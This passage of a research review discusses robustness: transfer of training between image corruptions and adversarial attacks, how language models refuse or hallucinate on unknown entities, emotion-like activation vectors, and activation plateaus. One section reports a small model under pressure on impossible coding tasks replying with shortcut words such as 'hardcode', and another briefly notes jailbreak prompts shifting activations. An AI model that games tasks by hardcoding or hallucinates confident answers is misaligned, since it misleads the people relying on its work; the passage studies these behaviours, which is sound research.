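The gain almost disappeared on the mixed images, which is evidence against one shift shared by all the corruptions. Mixing also combined five levels of severity, so differences in the size of the shift could explain some of the failure. But if all the corruptions had moved the activations in the same direction, correcting for the average size should still have helped. The failure on ImageNet-A may have a different cause, since Schneider and colleagues think the main problem there is which features the network has learned to use.

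Batch normalization is not the original cause of the weakness. ResNet50 networks without it did slightly better on corrupted images than the standard version, but worse than the repaired one. Schneider and colleagues suspect that corruption also shifts the activations in these networks, but in a way that is harder to correct.

### Why transfer of protection is a stronger test

Almost any serious damage to an image lowers accuracy, so a shared drop in accuracy is weak evidence of a shared cause. Blur might weaken units that respond to edges, while noise activates units that respond to texture, and both could lower accuracy by the same amount. If both lowered accuracy by shifting the activations of the same layer, training that layer to stay stable under blur should also help with noise. Biologists use similar reasoning when they test whether exposure to one stress protects cells against another.

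Testing whether protection transfers can mislead in both directions. Protection may appear to transfer because the new training improved the network in general. It may also fail to transfer even though both perturbations disrupt the same layer. For example, a network trained on blur might learn to undo blur in its first few layers, while noise still triggers the fault in a later layer. Transfer therefore doesn't prove that there is a common pathway, whereas a successful intervention on a component would. But a general protective response should produce transfer between many kinds of perturbation, and experimenters can check this without knowing where in the network the response occurs.

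### Training on one kind of noise

Geirhos and colleagues trained a separate ResNet50 on each of several distortions. Each network did much better on the distortion it was trained on than human observers, who saw each image for a fifth of a second. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise was close to chance on uniform noise. Training on uniform noise helped just as little with salt-and-pepper noise, although the two look much alike to people.

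Training on more kinds of distortion did not solve the problem. Two further networks each trained on every distortion except one of these two noises, and reached high accuracy on the eight distortions they had seen. On the noise they had not seen, accuracy was only 11 to 14 per cent, compared with 6.25 per cent for chance and more than 70 per cent for a network trained on that noise.

Some networks trained on both uniform noise and a second distortion improved on distortions they had not trained on, but they had trained for twice as long as the networks with a single distortion. A network trained only on uniform noise also improved with longer training, so Geirhos and colleagues think the extra training may explain most of the gain.

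In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) found much better transfer between types of noise. They divided each network's accuracy on perturbed images by its accuracy on clean ones, so a score of 1 means no loss. A standard ResNet18 that classified photographs into five groups of animals scored between 0.79 and 0.87 on three kinds of noise. After training on any one of them, it scored at least 0.96 on all three. Training on one of four kinds of blur also helped with the others, raising scores from 0.61–0.80 to at least 0.89. This conflicts with the earlier work on blur that Hendrycks and Dietterich cite.

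The strength of the noise may explain the difference. In Laugros and colleagues' experiments, the standard network lost at most about a fifth of its accuracy to noise, while the stronger noise that Geirhos and colleagues used reduced most networks' accuracy nearly to chance. A network might withstand mild noise of any type by relying less on fine detail, but might need to learn the specific pattern of stronger noise. Testing the same two types of noise at increasing strengths would show whether transfer disappears at some strength.

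Laugros and colleagues found little transfer between perturbations that are less alike. A network trained on nine kinds of perturbation, including blur, rotation and contrast changes, scored 0.83 on Gaussian noise, which was not among them, compared with 0.81 for the standard network.

### Attacks that require opposite defences

Protection against one attack can even conflict with protection against another. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) studied two ways of limiting an attacker. An ℓ∞ attack can change every pixel, but each by no more than ε. An ℓ1 attack is limited in the total size of its changes, so it can change a few pixels a lot.

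"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" proves that standard accuracy and adversarial robustness can conflict in a simple task where the label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature is also +1 or −1 and usually equals y. Many weak features each have a mean of yη, where η is small, and a standard deviation of 1. With 10,000 weak features and η at 0.03, their sum has a mean of 300y and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right label 99.9 per cent of the time.

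An ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.06 can change the sum by 600, enough to reverse the average sum, but it is too small to flip the strong feature. An ℓ1 attack with a total limit of 2 can flip the strong feature but changes the sum by at most 2. A classifier can therefore withstand the ℓ∞ attack by using only the strong feature, or the ℓ1 attack by using only the weak ones.

The classifier cannot withstand both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks. If the strong feature indicates +1 and the weak features indicate −1, the input could be a +1 example after an ℓ∞ attack or a −1 example after an ℓ1 attack. The classifier cannot tell which, so either answer will be wrong in one of the two cases. Tramèr and Boneh show that, as a result, no classifier can have an average error below one half over the two attacks. They prove a similar but slightly weaker result for ℓ∞ attacks and small rotations and shifts of the image.

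On real photographs from CIFAR10, the conflict was only partial. A standard network got every image wrong under either attack. A network trained against ℓ∞ attacks got 71.0 per cent right under those attacks, but only 16.4 per cent when the attacker could choose the more damaging of the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks for each image. A network trained only against ℓ1 attacks still got 53.4 per cent right under ℓ∞ attacks. A network trained against both got 61.1 per cent right when the attacker could choose, compared with a best possible 66.2 per cent if there had been no trade-off. Training against rotations and shifts gave no protection against ℓ∞ attacks, under which accuracy stayed at zero.

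Tramèr and Boneh also found how one defence worked on handwritten digits. The first layer of the network trained against ℓ∞ attacks had learned to ignore pixel values below ε. Most pixels in these images are zero, so the attack could not raise them enough to affect the next layer. An attack that makes larger changes to fewer pixels gets past this filter. The defence is therefore specific to small changes and always active, rather than a general response triggered by disturbance.

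### Gains on noise and losses on contrast

Training against adversarial attacks could still protect against ordinary corruption. Laugros and colleagues tested this with the fast gradient sign attack and with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the same kind of step. The table shows the resulting networks' scores on five of the ten perturbations tested, and the last column gives the average over all ten.

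| Training | Gaussian noise | Blur | Contrast | Brightness | Translation | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Fast gradient sign attack | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| PGD | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

In the networks Laugros and colleagues tested, adversarial training clearly affects robustness to common perturbations. It greatly improves robustness to noise and blur but reduces robustness to translation and to changes in contrast and brightness. These gains and losses cancel out, so only the average supports the paper's conclusion that robustness to attacks and robustness to common perturbations are independent.

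A network trained on all ten perturbations had an average score of 0.97 on them, but it did no better than the standard network under attacks that used full knowledge of the network. Its score under the fast gradient sign attack was 0.02, the same as the standard network's. Training on one attack did help against another. A network trained on the fast gradient sign attack scored 0.27 under projected gradient descent (PGD), compared with 0.00 for the standard network.

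*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin et al., 2019) relates this pattern to spatial frequency. High frequencies make up the fine detail in an image, and low frequencies make up gradual changes across it. Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training and training with Gaussian noise both made networks more robust to corruptions concentrated in high frequencies but less robust to those concentrated in low frequencies, such as fog. A network that learns to rely less on fine detail has to rely more on coarse structure, which fog and low contrast weaken.

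Which layers are best to retrain also depends on the kind of shift. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, retrained only some of a network's layers on a small amount of data from the new setting. Retraining the first layers worked best for corrupted images. Retraining later layers worked best for other shifts, including the last layers when the relationship between features and labels had changed. If every shift caused errors through the same component, retraining that component would probably work best each time. This evidence is indirect, however, because a later layer can learn to compensate for a fault that arises earlier.

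### Overlapping families of failure

The experiments fit overlapping failures better than a single failure or completely separate ones. Protection against one kind of mild noise transfers well to other kinds, and the same is true of blurs. Protection transfers partly between gradient-based attacks but poorly from corruptions to attacks, and training against attacks makes networks worse on some corruptions. Language models also show partial overlap. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) found that different kinds of jailbreak prompts shift a model's activations in partly similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.6.

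The losses are stronger evidence against a general protective response than the cases without transfer. Training may fail to transfer because it found a shortcut specific to one perturbation, but a loss means that what helps with one perturbation makes performance on another worse. A loss also suggests that the two perturbations are connected. If performance under noise and under low contrast both depend on how much a network relies on fine detail, they share a factor, but improving each requires changing that reliance in a different direction.

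Some of the overlap may come from the images rather than the network. Tramèr and Boneh found that their CIFAR10 networks with combined training tended to withstand either both attacks on an image or neither. They suggest that some images are easier to classify robustly whatever the perturbation. Comparing only which images fail could therefore show a strong correlation between two attacks that work through different features.

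The strongest evidence against separate failures comes from networks trained on much more data. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) repeats the finding that training on some distortions gives little or no protection against others. But it reports that networks trained on at least 14 million images came close to human robustness over 17 test sets, and that two of them did better than people on a combined measure. Schneider and colleagues found that resetting the activation statistics no longer helped a network pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, probably because pretraining had already removed much of the shift.

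One change in training can therefore improve robustness to many distortions at once. Such networks may have learned features that persist under many kinds of distortion, or they may simply have seen enough blurred, noisy and filtered photographs to learn each case separately. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by inventing a distortion that is certain to be absent from the training data, matching its strength to that of familiar ones, and testing whether the larger training set still helps.

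## How language models answer questions they have no knowledge of

A question can be unfamiliar to a language model even if its wording is ordinary. "Which sport does Michael Batkin play?" has the same form as thousands of other questions, but a model's training text may contain nothing about anyone with that name. The model might refuse to answer, or it might hallucinate, meaning it makes up a fluent answer. If these responses follow one pattern whatever the question is about, they may be a language model's version of the fallback to the OCS in image classifiers.

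### A guess learned from unfamiliar examples

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, and fine-tuning trains it on a smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers. Some of these examples are about things the pretraining text hardly covered. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) propose that these unfamiliar examples determine how the model later responds to questions it can't answer.

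For a familiar example, the pretrained model already links the question to its answer, which makes the example easy to learn. An unfamiliar example has no such link, but training can still reduce the loss by teaching the model what kind of answer tends to go with unfamiliar questions. The best response that ignores the question is

P\* = arg min over P of Σᵢ L(P, sᵢ),

where the sum covers only the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples, L is the loss, and sᵢ is the target answer or reward for example i. Kang and colleagues call this an intelligent "blind guess". The formula matches that of the OCS, except that the OCS covers all the training examples.

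They tested the idea on Llama 2 7B, a model with about seven billion weights, using multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) and short trivia questions (TriviaQA). Before fine-tuning, they counted an exam question as unfamiliar if the model gave the right letter a probability below about 70 per cent, and a trivia question as unfamiliar if more than six of the model's 12 sampled answers were wrong. The table shows how the fallback changed with the treatment of unfamiliar examples.

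| Type of fine-tuning | Treatment of unfamiliar examples | Output on unfamiliar test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, exam questions | Answers A to D equally common | Approached equal probabilities |
| Supervised, exam questions | Half B, half C | Approached half B, half C |
| Supervised, trivia | True answers | Mostly wrong answers |
| Supervised, trivia | "I don't know" | Increasingly "I don't know" |
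| Reinforcement learning, both | Abstaining scores −3 | Increasingly guesses |
| Reinforcement learning, both | Abstaining scores 0 | Increasingly abstains |
| Predicting rewards, both | All responses correct | High predicted rewards |
| Predicting rewards, both | All responses incorrect | Low predicted rewards |

The second row distinguishes the blind guess from the ordinary OCS. Half the fine-tuning examples were familiar, with the four letters equally common, and half were unfamiliar, with answers split evenly between B and C. Across the whole set, B and C therefore made up 37.5 per cent each, and A and D 12.5 per cent each. A fallback to the OCS of the whole set would reproduce those shares, but the predictions approached the even split between B and C found only in the unfamiliar examples.

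In reinforcement learning, a right answer scored +2 and a wrong one −3. A random guess among four letters therefore scores 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75 on average, so guessing is better than abstaining when abstaining scores −3, but worse when it scores 0. On questions it couldn't answer, the model guessed in the first case and abstained in the second.

A model trained on many "I don't know" labels might simply give that answer often. To rule this out, Kang and colleagues trained a second model with the same share of "I don't know" labels, but did not reserve them for unfamiliar questions. Only the first model, whose "I don't know" labels were reserved for unfamiliar questions, varied its responses with familiarity, so something in its activations must distinguish familiar questions from unfamiliar ones. The lack of a learned link between a question and an answer might be enough to do this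 without a dedicated detector.

They also used the effect to make longer answers more accurate. They trained a reward model, which scores responses during reinforcement learning, on examples where unfamiliar claims mostly had low scores. The reward model then stopped overrating such claims. With this reward model, 64 per cent of the facts in generated biographies were true, compared with 53 per cent with a standard reward model and 47 per cent with supervised fine-tuning alone. For summaries of books and films, the figures were 80, 54 and 45 per cent.

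In longer answers, the blind guess sometimes depends on the input. When Kang and colleagues asked for the premise of *Sam and Friends*, an old television puppet show, the model with only supervised fine-tuning described a small yellow dog named Sam. The answer was wrong, but it used the title and had the form of a plot summary. For open questions, the kind of answer probably stays constant while the content varies. The experiments changed only the training data, so they can't show which components of the model produce the guess.

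### Neurons that lower confidence

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found neurons that move predictions towards or away from the token frequencies of the training text in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. These frequencies are the OCS for next-token prediction. Each neuron is a single activation inside a layer, and it adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to its value. In Pythia 410M, a small model with public training text, less certain predictions tended to be closer to the token frequencies.

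Stolfo and colleagues replaced the activation of one neuron at a time with its average value and measured the change in the loss. They then repeated this while keeping the logits fixed along the direction that represents token frequency. This removed a substantial part of the effect for some neurons in the last layer, so those neurons act partly through that direction. One of them lowers the model's confidence by making common tokens less likely. The model predicts common tokens more often than they occur, so suppressing them brings its output closer to the true frequencies.

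A second group, called entropy neurons, lowers confidence without favouring particular tokens. These neurons write to the approximate null space of the last layer, the directions that have almost no direct effect on the logits. They still change the output because the model normalizes the residual stream before that layer. Suppose the residual stream is (3, 4, 0), with a length of 5, and the last layer does not use the third number. If a neuron adds 12 there, the length becomes 13. Dividing by the length then makes the first two numbers 5/13 as large as they would otherwise be, and the logits shrink by the same factor. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 become about 1.5, 0.4 and 0, and the top token's probability falls from 93.6 to 65 per cent.

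Stolfo and colleagues confirmed that entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small act partly through the normalization factor. They replaced the activations of six entropy neurons and 100 random neurons with their average values, with the factor either free to change or held fixed. Holding it fixed removed much of the effect of this replacement for the entropy neurons but made no significant difference for the random ones.

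One of these neurons responds to repetition. When GPT-2 Small was given the same 100 tokens of text twice in a row, it became much more confident during the repeat. Preventing the neuron from rising above its first-half average made the model even more confident, reducing the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of its predictions by up to 70 per cent. The neuron slightly increases the loss when the model is right but prevents very large losses when it is confidently wrong. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. Disabling three that detect repetition returned the neuron to nearly its earlier level.

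Highly predictable text is known to trigger this regulated mechanism, but Stolfo and colleagues did not test whether the same neurons respond to questions beyond a model's knowledge. Even if they do, moving the model's predictions towards token frequencies would favour common words such as "the", which doesn't explain a fluent refusal.

### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found components more closely tied to missing knowledge. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that approximate a layer's activations as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned set. Each vector is called a feature, and many features correspond to something people can recognise.

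One study tested versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 on basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. For each feature inside the models, the researchers compared how often it was active on known and unknown entities, then ranked the features by the smallest difference they showed across the four types. The features that best separated known from unknown entities across all four types were in the middle layers.

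In Gemma 2 2B, the best feature for known entities was active on "Michael Jordan", and the best feature for unknown entities was active on "Michael Joordan". The unknown-entity feature was also active on the invented film "20 Angry Men" and the invented song "Turquoise Submarine". A spelling mistake and a made-up title can therefore activate the same feature, but these are examples, not a systematic comparison of corrupted and unfamiliar text.

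Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, which had only been pretrained, and then intervened on the chat version. Adding the unknown-entity vector during questions about unknown entities raised the refusal rate to almost 100 per cent for all four entity types. It could also make the model refuse a question about a well-known player. When they changed the weights so that no layer could write in the unknown-entity direction, refusals fell sharply. Adding the known-entity vector reduced refusals slightly, and in one case made the model invent facts about a non-existent player.

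The unknown-entity feature is a reasonable candidate for a common pathway for unfamiliar names in Gemma 2 2B. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The added vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream, which is a large change.

The features also affect how the model retrieves facts. Some later attention heads move information from an entity's name to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity vector to a known name reduced this attention, while adding the known-entity vector increased it. Here a specific internal signal can reduce the information that reaches the output, whereas the image classifiers lost information across many layers.

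### Refusal by default

Researchers at Anthropic traced a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku using attribution graphs, which estimate how features influence one another and the output on a particular prompt. When they asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays, a group of "can't answer" features led it to apologize. Features that are active on almost any chat prompt activated this group, which suggests that the model declines to answer by default. Features for unfamiliar names activated the group further.

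For Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers inhibited the "can't answer" group, and the model answered "Basketball". The researchers tested the circuit by changing these features:

- Activating the known-answer features on the Batkin question suppressed the refusal and made the model name an apparently random sport, in some cases chess.
- Inhibiting the known-answer features on the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".
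- Activating the unknown-name features on the Jordan question was not enough to produce a refusal.

The last result differs from the one in Gemma 2 2B, where adding the unknown-entity vector could make the model refuse a question about a famous player. The two experiments used different models, features and intervention strengths, so the difference doesn't show which circuit is typical. The changes to Claude's features also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, and the researchers think they found only part of the mechanism.

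### An alarm and a default compared

A model could refuse unfamiliar questions because unfamiliarity triggers refusal, or because it refuses by default and familiarity suppresses the refusal. Suppose the model refuses when a refusal score is positive, and let u and k be the activities of an unknown-name feature and a known-name feature. The score might be −2 + 5u in the first case and 3 − 5k in the second.

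| Input | k | u | Score with an alarm | Score with a default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known name | 1 | 0 | −2, answers | −2, answers |
| Unknown name | 0 | 1 | 3, refuses | 3, refuses |
| Neither feature active | 0 | 0 | −2, answers | 3, refuses |
| Both features active | 1 | 1 | 3, refuses | −2, answers |

The two designs give the same results for ordinary known and unknown names (the first two rows), but different results when the known-name feature is blocked on a familiar question (the third row). Blocking it leaves both features inactive, which produces a refusal only if refusal is the default. In the Jordan experiment, this sometimes produced signs of uncertainty, which partly supports refusal being the default. Claude's circuit seems to combine the two designs, because the unfamiliar-name features also push towards refusal.

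A model that refuses unless it recognizes the subject of a question can respond the same way to many kinds of disturbance without detecting any of them. A misspelling, an invented name and random changes to the activations could all leave the refusal in place by preventing recognition. The model would then appear to have a general detector for disturbances. This fits the familiarity hypothesis for image classifiers, that the network reacts mainly to the absence of familiar features. A similar default answer of "No" may also affect how models report changes to their own activations.

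The main weakness of refusing by default is false recognition. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper that he did not write. His name had weakly activated some of the known-entity and known-answer features, even though the model couldn't name any of his papers. Strongly inhibiting those features made the model refuse. So recognising a person can turn off the refusal even when the model lacks the requested fact, much as adding familiar features to a picture of a new class makes an image classifier accept it.

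A regulated response must, by definition, be switched on by disturbance, so a pathway that is simply on by default does not qualify. It can still help in the same way, since suppressing it on the Batkin question made the model invent an answer instead of appropriately refusing.

### Wrong answers without a hedge

*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, word wrong answers more tentatively than right ones, as they should if a lack of knowledge reliably produced caution. The models answered 142 factual questions, both in full and without the main identifying detail. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

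The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on 33.7 per cent of the incomplete questions. They answered the rest, and 52.0 per cent of those answers were wrong, compared with 39.1 per cent of the answers to complete questions. Across both versions of the questions, 24.7 per cent of wrong answers contained a hedge such as "I think" or "might", compared with 11.1 per cent of correct answers.

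Sadi and colleagues rated the wording of answers on three levels, and the ratings separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.56, where chance is 0.5. The hedging rates explain why the result is so close to chance. In a random pair of one wrong and one right answer, only the wrong one contains a hedge about 22 per cent of the time, and only the right one about 8 per cent. In the other 70 per cent, both or neither contain a hedge, and AUROC counts these ties as half. Hedging alone therefore gives 0.22 + 0.35 = 0.57, close to the three-level result.

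This is evidence against a consistent outward response when models are likely to be wrong, but it tests missing knowledge less directly. Half the prompts contained questions that lacked information, so errors on them need not reflect gaps in what the model had learned. Even on complete questions, an error may come from a common misconception. Some of the exam questions also referred to answer options that the models never saw, and the instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have discouraged hedging.

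The models still answered 98.3 per cent of the complete questions, many of them wrongly, which shows a limit of default refusal. False recognition could explain this, since most of the questions mention familiar people or subjects, but Sadi and colleagues did not examine the models' activations.

A model's activations may contain more information about errors than its wording does. Ferrando and colleagues studied questions that chat models had answered rather than refused. In one version of Gemma, a single feature measured just before the answer separated correct answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same feature was active on phrases about missing information, such as a statement that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. The AUROC for wording comes from a different model and different questions, so the gap between the two is only suggestive. This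 feature differs from the ones for unknown entities, so even within question answering, models may not represent "unknown" in a single way.

### Emotion-like representations under pressure

Another possible shared response is a representation of distress that becomes active under different kinds of pressure. In *Under Pressure*, Usman (2026) looked for such a representation in Qwen 3.5 0.8B, a very small language model. He gave it four impossible programming tasks, such as summing a list of any length in a fixed amount of time without a loop. He then sent one of eight follow-up messages and compared the activations at the end of the final reply with those after a calm message.

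The table shows results from 20 conversations per message. "Distance" is the length of the average shift in the last layer. The other columns count replies with words that suggest a shortcut, such as "hardcode", and replies with words that admit the problem, such as "impossible".

| Message | Distance from calm | Shortcut words | Admission of the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 41.0 | 3 | 3 |
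| Approval from senior staff | 39.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Curiosity | 34.8 | 0 | 6 |
| Threat to the project | 27.8 | 2 | 2 |
| Encouragement | 24.6 | 0 | 4 |
| Shame | 24.3 | 0 | 2 |
| Permission to take a shortcut | 24.1 | 11 | 0 |
| Calm | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The shifts for urgency and approval had a cosine similarity of 0.957, and a clustering method put all five pressure-like messages in one group and curiosity and encouragement in another. The pressure-like messages seem to have had a similar internal effect, but the behaviour varied. The message with the smallest shift led to by far the most shortcut words, probably because it explicitly allowed a shortcut.

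Some of the similarity comes from the method, which subtracts the same calm average to compute every shift. Two shifts computed this way would have a cosine of 0.5 even if the three average vectors involved were unrelated and equal in length. This can't explain a cosine as high as 0.957, or one of −0.252 between urgency and curiosity. However, the urgency and approval messages both mention shipping the result, so their content is more alike than one would expect from their labels. Usman also took the activations from the end of the reply, where they may reflect what the model had written rather than a lasting response to pressure.

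His intervention does not support a shared cause in the smaller model. Adding the shift for the shortcut message reduced the model's probability of choosing a shortcut from 15.8 to 11.8 per cent, whereas a shared cause would be expected to raise it. In a model with two billion weights, the probability rose from 51.8 to 58.7 per cent. Both results come from only four test prompts.

Work on a much larger model found more specific representations. For *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories in which a character felt one of 171 emotions. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the model's activations on that emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They then measured how active these vectors were on prompts that implied an emotion without naming it. An eviction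 notice activated the "desperate" vector, a break-in the "afraid" vector and a dog's death the "sad" vector.

The vectors also influenced the model's choices. Sofroniew and colleagues asked it to choose between pairs of activities and used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. The researchers stress that such effects do not imply that the model has feelings.

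One vector, "loving", was active in all 12 test situations, which included a child's first steps and a wedding anniversary as well as the eviction and the break-in. The researchers think it reflects the model's tendency to reply with empathy, so it isn't a sign of distress. The method would also make a fully general response hard to find, because subtracting the average over all emotions removes anything they have in common. A response shared only by the distressing emotions could remain. Blocking the component that the "desperate", "afraid" and "sad" vectors share, and checking whether the model's behaviour changes in all three situations, would test for this.

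## How later layers correct small changes to activations

Small changes to a language model's residual stream at one layer often have surprisingly little effect on the output. If later layers remove small changes regardless of cause, this removal is a better candidate for a shared response than most of the effects in image classifiers. But a change can also have little effect without being removed, because no later neuron is sensitive to it or because it becomes small relative to what later layers add.

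### Plateaus around real activations

The basic experiment starts with the residual-stream vector a at the last token of a prompt, in an early layer. The researcher moves it slightly in a chosen direction, patches the result back into the model, and measures how much the late activations or the next-token probabilities change. They repeat this with larger and larger moves. Many experiments rotate the vector by an angle θ so that its length stays the same:

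a(θ) = cos θ · a + sin θ · ‖a‖ · u,

where u has a length of 1 and is at right angles to a. For a = (10, 0) and u = (0, 1), a rotation of 30 degrees gives (8.7, 5), which still has a length of 10.

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated activations of GPT-2 Small in random directions. The KL divergence between the old and new predictions barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees, which moves a vector by 68 per cent of its length. They call this flat stretch an activation plateau. When they started from artificial vectors, drawn at random with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the output began to change immediately.

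KL divergence exaggerates the flatness, because it grows with the square of a small change in the logits. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by measuring the distance between final-layer activations in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. Across 1,000 perturbations for each type of starting point, they still found flatter plateaus around real activations than around random vectors. They also built artificial activations from the features of a sparse autoencoder, matching how often the features are active and the angles between them. The plateaus around these were also weaker than those around real activations.

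### Stable regions and training

The same effect appears on a path between two prompts. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) recorded the activations A and B that two prompts produced after the first layer, then replaced A with A + α(B − A) for α from 0 to 1. One prompt was "The house at the end of the street was very", and the other ended with "in" instead of "very". As α increased, the output of Qwen2-0.5B, a small model, hardly changed at first, then changed sharply, then hardly changed again. For two prompts with similar meanings, one ending in "a cloud of mist" and the other in "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate.

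Janiak and colleagues conclude that the residual stream contains stable regions with sharp boundaries, and that similar prompts tend to share a region. They plot the change in output as a share of the total change between two prompts, so the plot can be a straight line even when the output changes very little. The regions are much larger than those in which a ReLU network computes a single affine function. A path between two dissimilar prompts seemed to cross only one boundary, though hundreds or thousands of units switched sign along it.

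Janiak and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from English books to test whether training creates these regions. Untrained OLMo models gave nearly straight lines, and the jump became sharper during training. Among OLMo and Qwen2 models with up to seven billion weights, larger models had sharper jumps. The researchers saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

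The architecture alone therefore doesn't produce stable regions, but training may not have specifically rewarded error correction. A model that predicts text well has to treat many slightly different inputs alike, and this could make it insensitive to small changes without any mechanism for correcting them.

### Which directions leave the plateau first

Many researchers think that language models represent more features than the residual stream has dimensions, which they call superposition. The feature directions then can't all be at right angles, so each active feature slightly activates others. If two directions have a cosine of 0.1, an activation of 5 on one appears as 0.5 on the other. The theory behind these experiments therefore predicts that a network that computes with such features has to remove this interference but keep the real signals, for example by setting activations below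 a threshold to zero.

With a threshold, two perturbations of the same length can have very different effects. Suppose the threshold is 1 and a perturbation has length 3. If it points along a single feature direction, it raises that feature by 3, which exceeds the threshold. If it is spread evenly over 100 orthogonal features, it raises each by 0.3, and none of them exceeds the threshold. Random directions are usually spread over many features, so they should have less effect than feature directions.

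In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this with three types of candidate feature direction and three types of control direction. They rotated activations at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B and took the median response over 30 short prompts. For each direction, they recorded the angle at which the change in the second-to-last layer passed a threshold.

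They then mixed pairs of directions. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the angles at which the two directions pass the threshold on their own, and θ the angle for a mixture with weights cos φ and sin φ. They fitted the exponent p in

(sin θ cos φ / sin θ₁)ᵖ + (sin θ sin φ / sin θ₂)ᵖ = 1.

Once each direction is scaled by its sensitivity, only the overall size of the change matters if p is 2. If p is above 2, a change that mixes directions has to be larger than a change along one pure direction to leave the plateau, as expected if the pure directions were features.

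| Type of direction | How the researchers obtained it | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Average difference between prompts that differ in one concept, such as gender | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 2.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder | The most active features of a trained autoencoder | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 2.19 |
| MELBO | A search for directions that most change later activations | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 2.16 |
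| PCA | Directions in which activations vary most | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 1.97 |
| Random difference | Average difference between randomly paired prompts | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 2.02 |
| Random | Drawn evenly from all directions | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 2.02 |

The exponents for the three candidate types are above 2, and those for the three controls are close to 2. For contrastive directions, the result held in five other models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B, at other layers, and with other measures of the output change, such as KL divergence. The mean exponent across all these variations was between 2.24 and 2.63. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually turned 40 pairs of contrastive directions into random ones, the median exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.

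The difference is consistent but small. For an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions, the formula gives a value of sin θ that is 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times the value for either direction alone. At the contrastive median of p = 2.30, that is only about 5 per cent larger. It would be 41 per cent larger if each direction had its own independent threshold.

The true effect may be larger, because the contrastive directions probably only approximate the model's features. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim applied their method to a toy network with known features, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions, and between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. Even with an exponent of 3.4, the mixture would need to go only 15 per cent farther. The MELBO result is less independent than the others, because the search favours directions where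 the response peaks, and mixtures are likely to produce a weaker response.

The model tolerates small changes to its activations in both random and meaningful directions, but tolerates meaningful ones slightly less. At every angle tested, the contrastive directions for wealth and gender changed the later activations more than random directions did on most prompts. This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if the model reacted most strongly to unfamiliar changes, because the random changes had the least effect.

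Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that the plateaus might not come from error correction. Later layers might instead push activations back towards the range that ordinary text produces, without treating features separately. The exponents would still show that the model is more sensitive to some directions than to their mixtures. The two researchers also report that a high exponent isn't enough to identify a feature, because a preliminary search for high exponents found directions that didn't behave like features.

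### Comparing with the right random errors

The choice of random control can change the conclusion. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and Heimersheim and Mendel found that random vectors have much more effect when their covariance reflects this.

Sparse autoencoders reproduce activations only approximately. Giglemiani and colleagues report that in 2024 Gurnee replaced an early activation with its reconstruction, which changed the model's predictions more than a random change of the same size did. This suggested that the reconstruction errors disturb something the model depends on. But later that year, Lee and Heimersheim found that the errors were not unusually harmful compared with more realistic random changes. Gurnee's result may therefore reflect the weak effect of noise spread evenly across all directions more than a property of the autoencoders.

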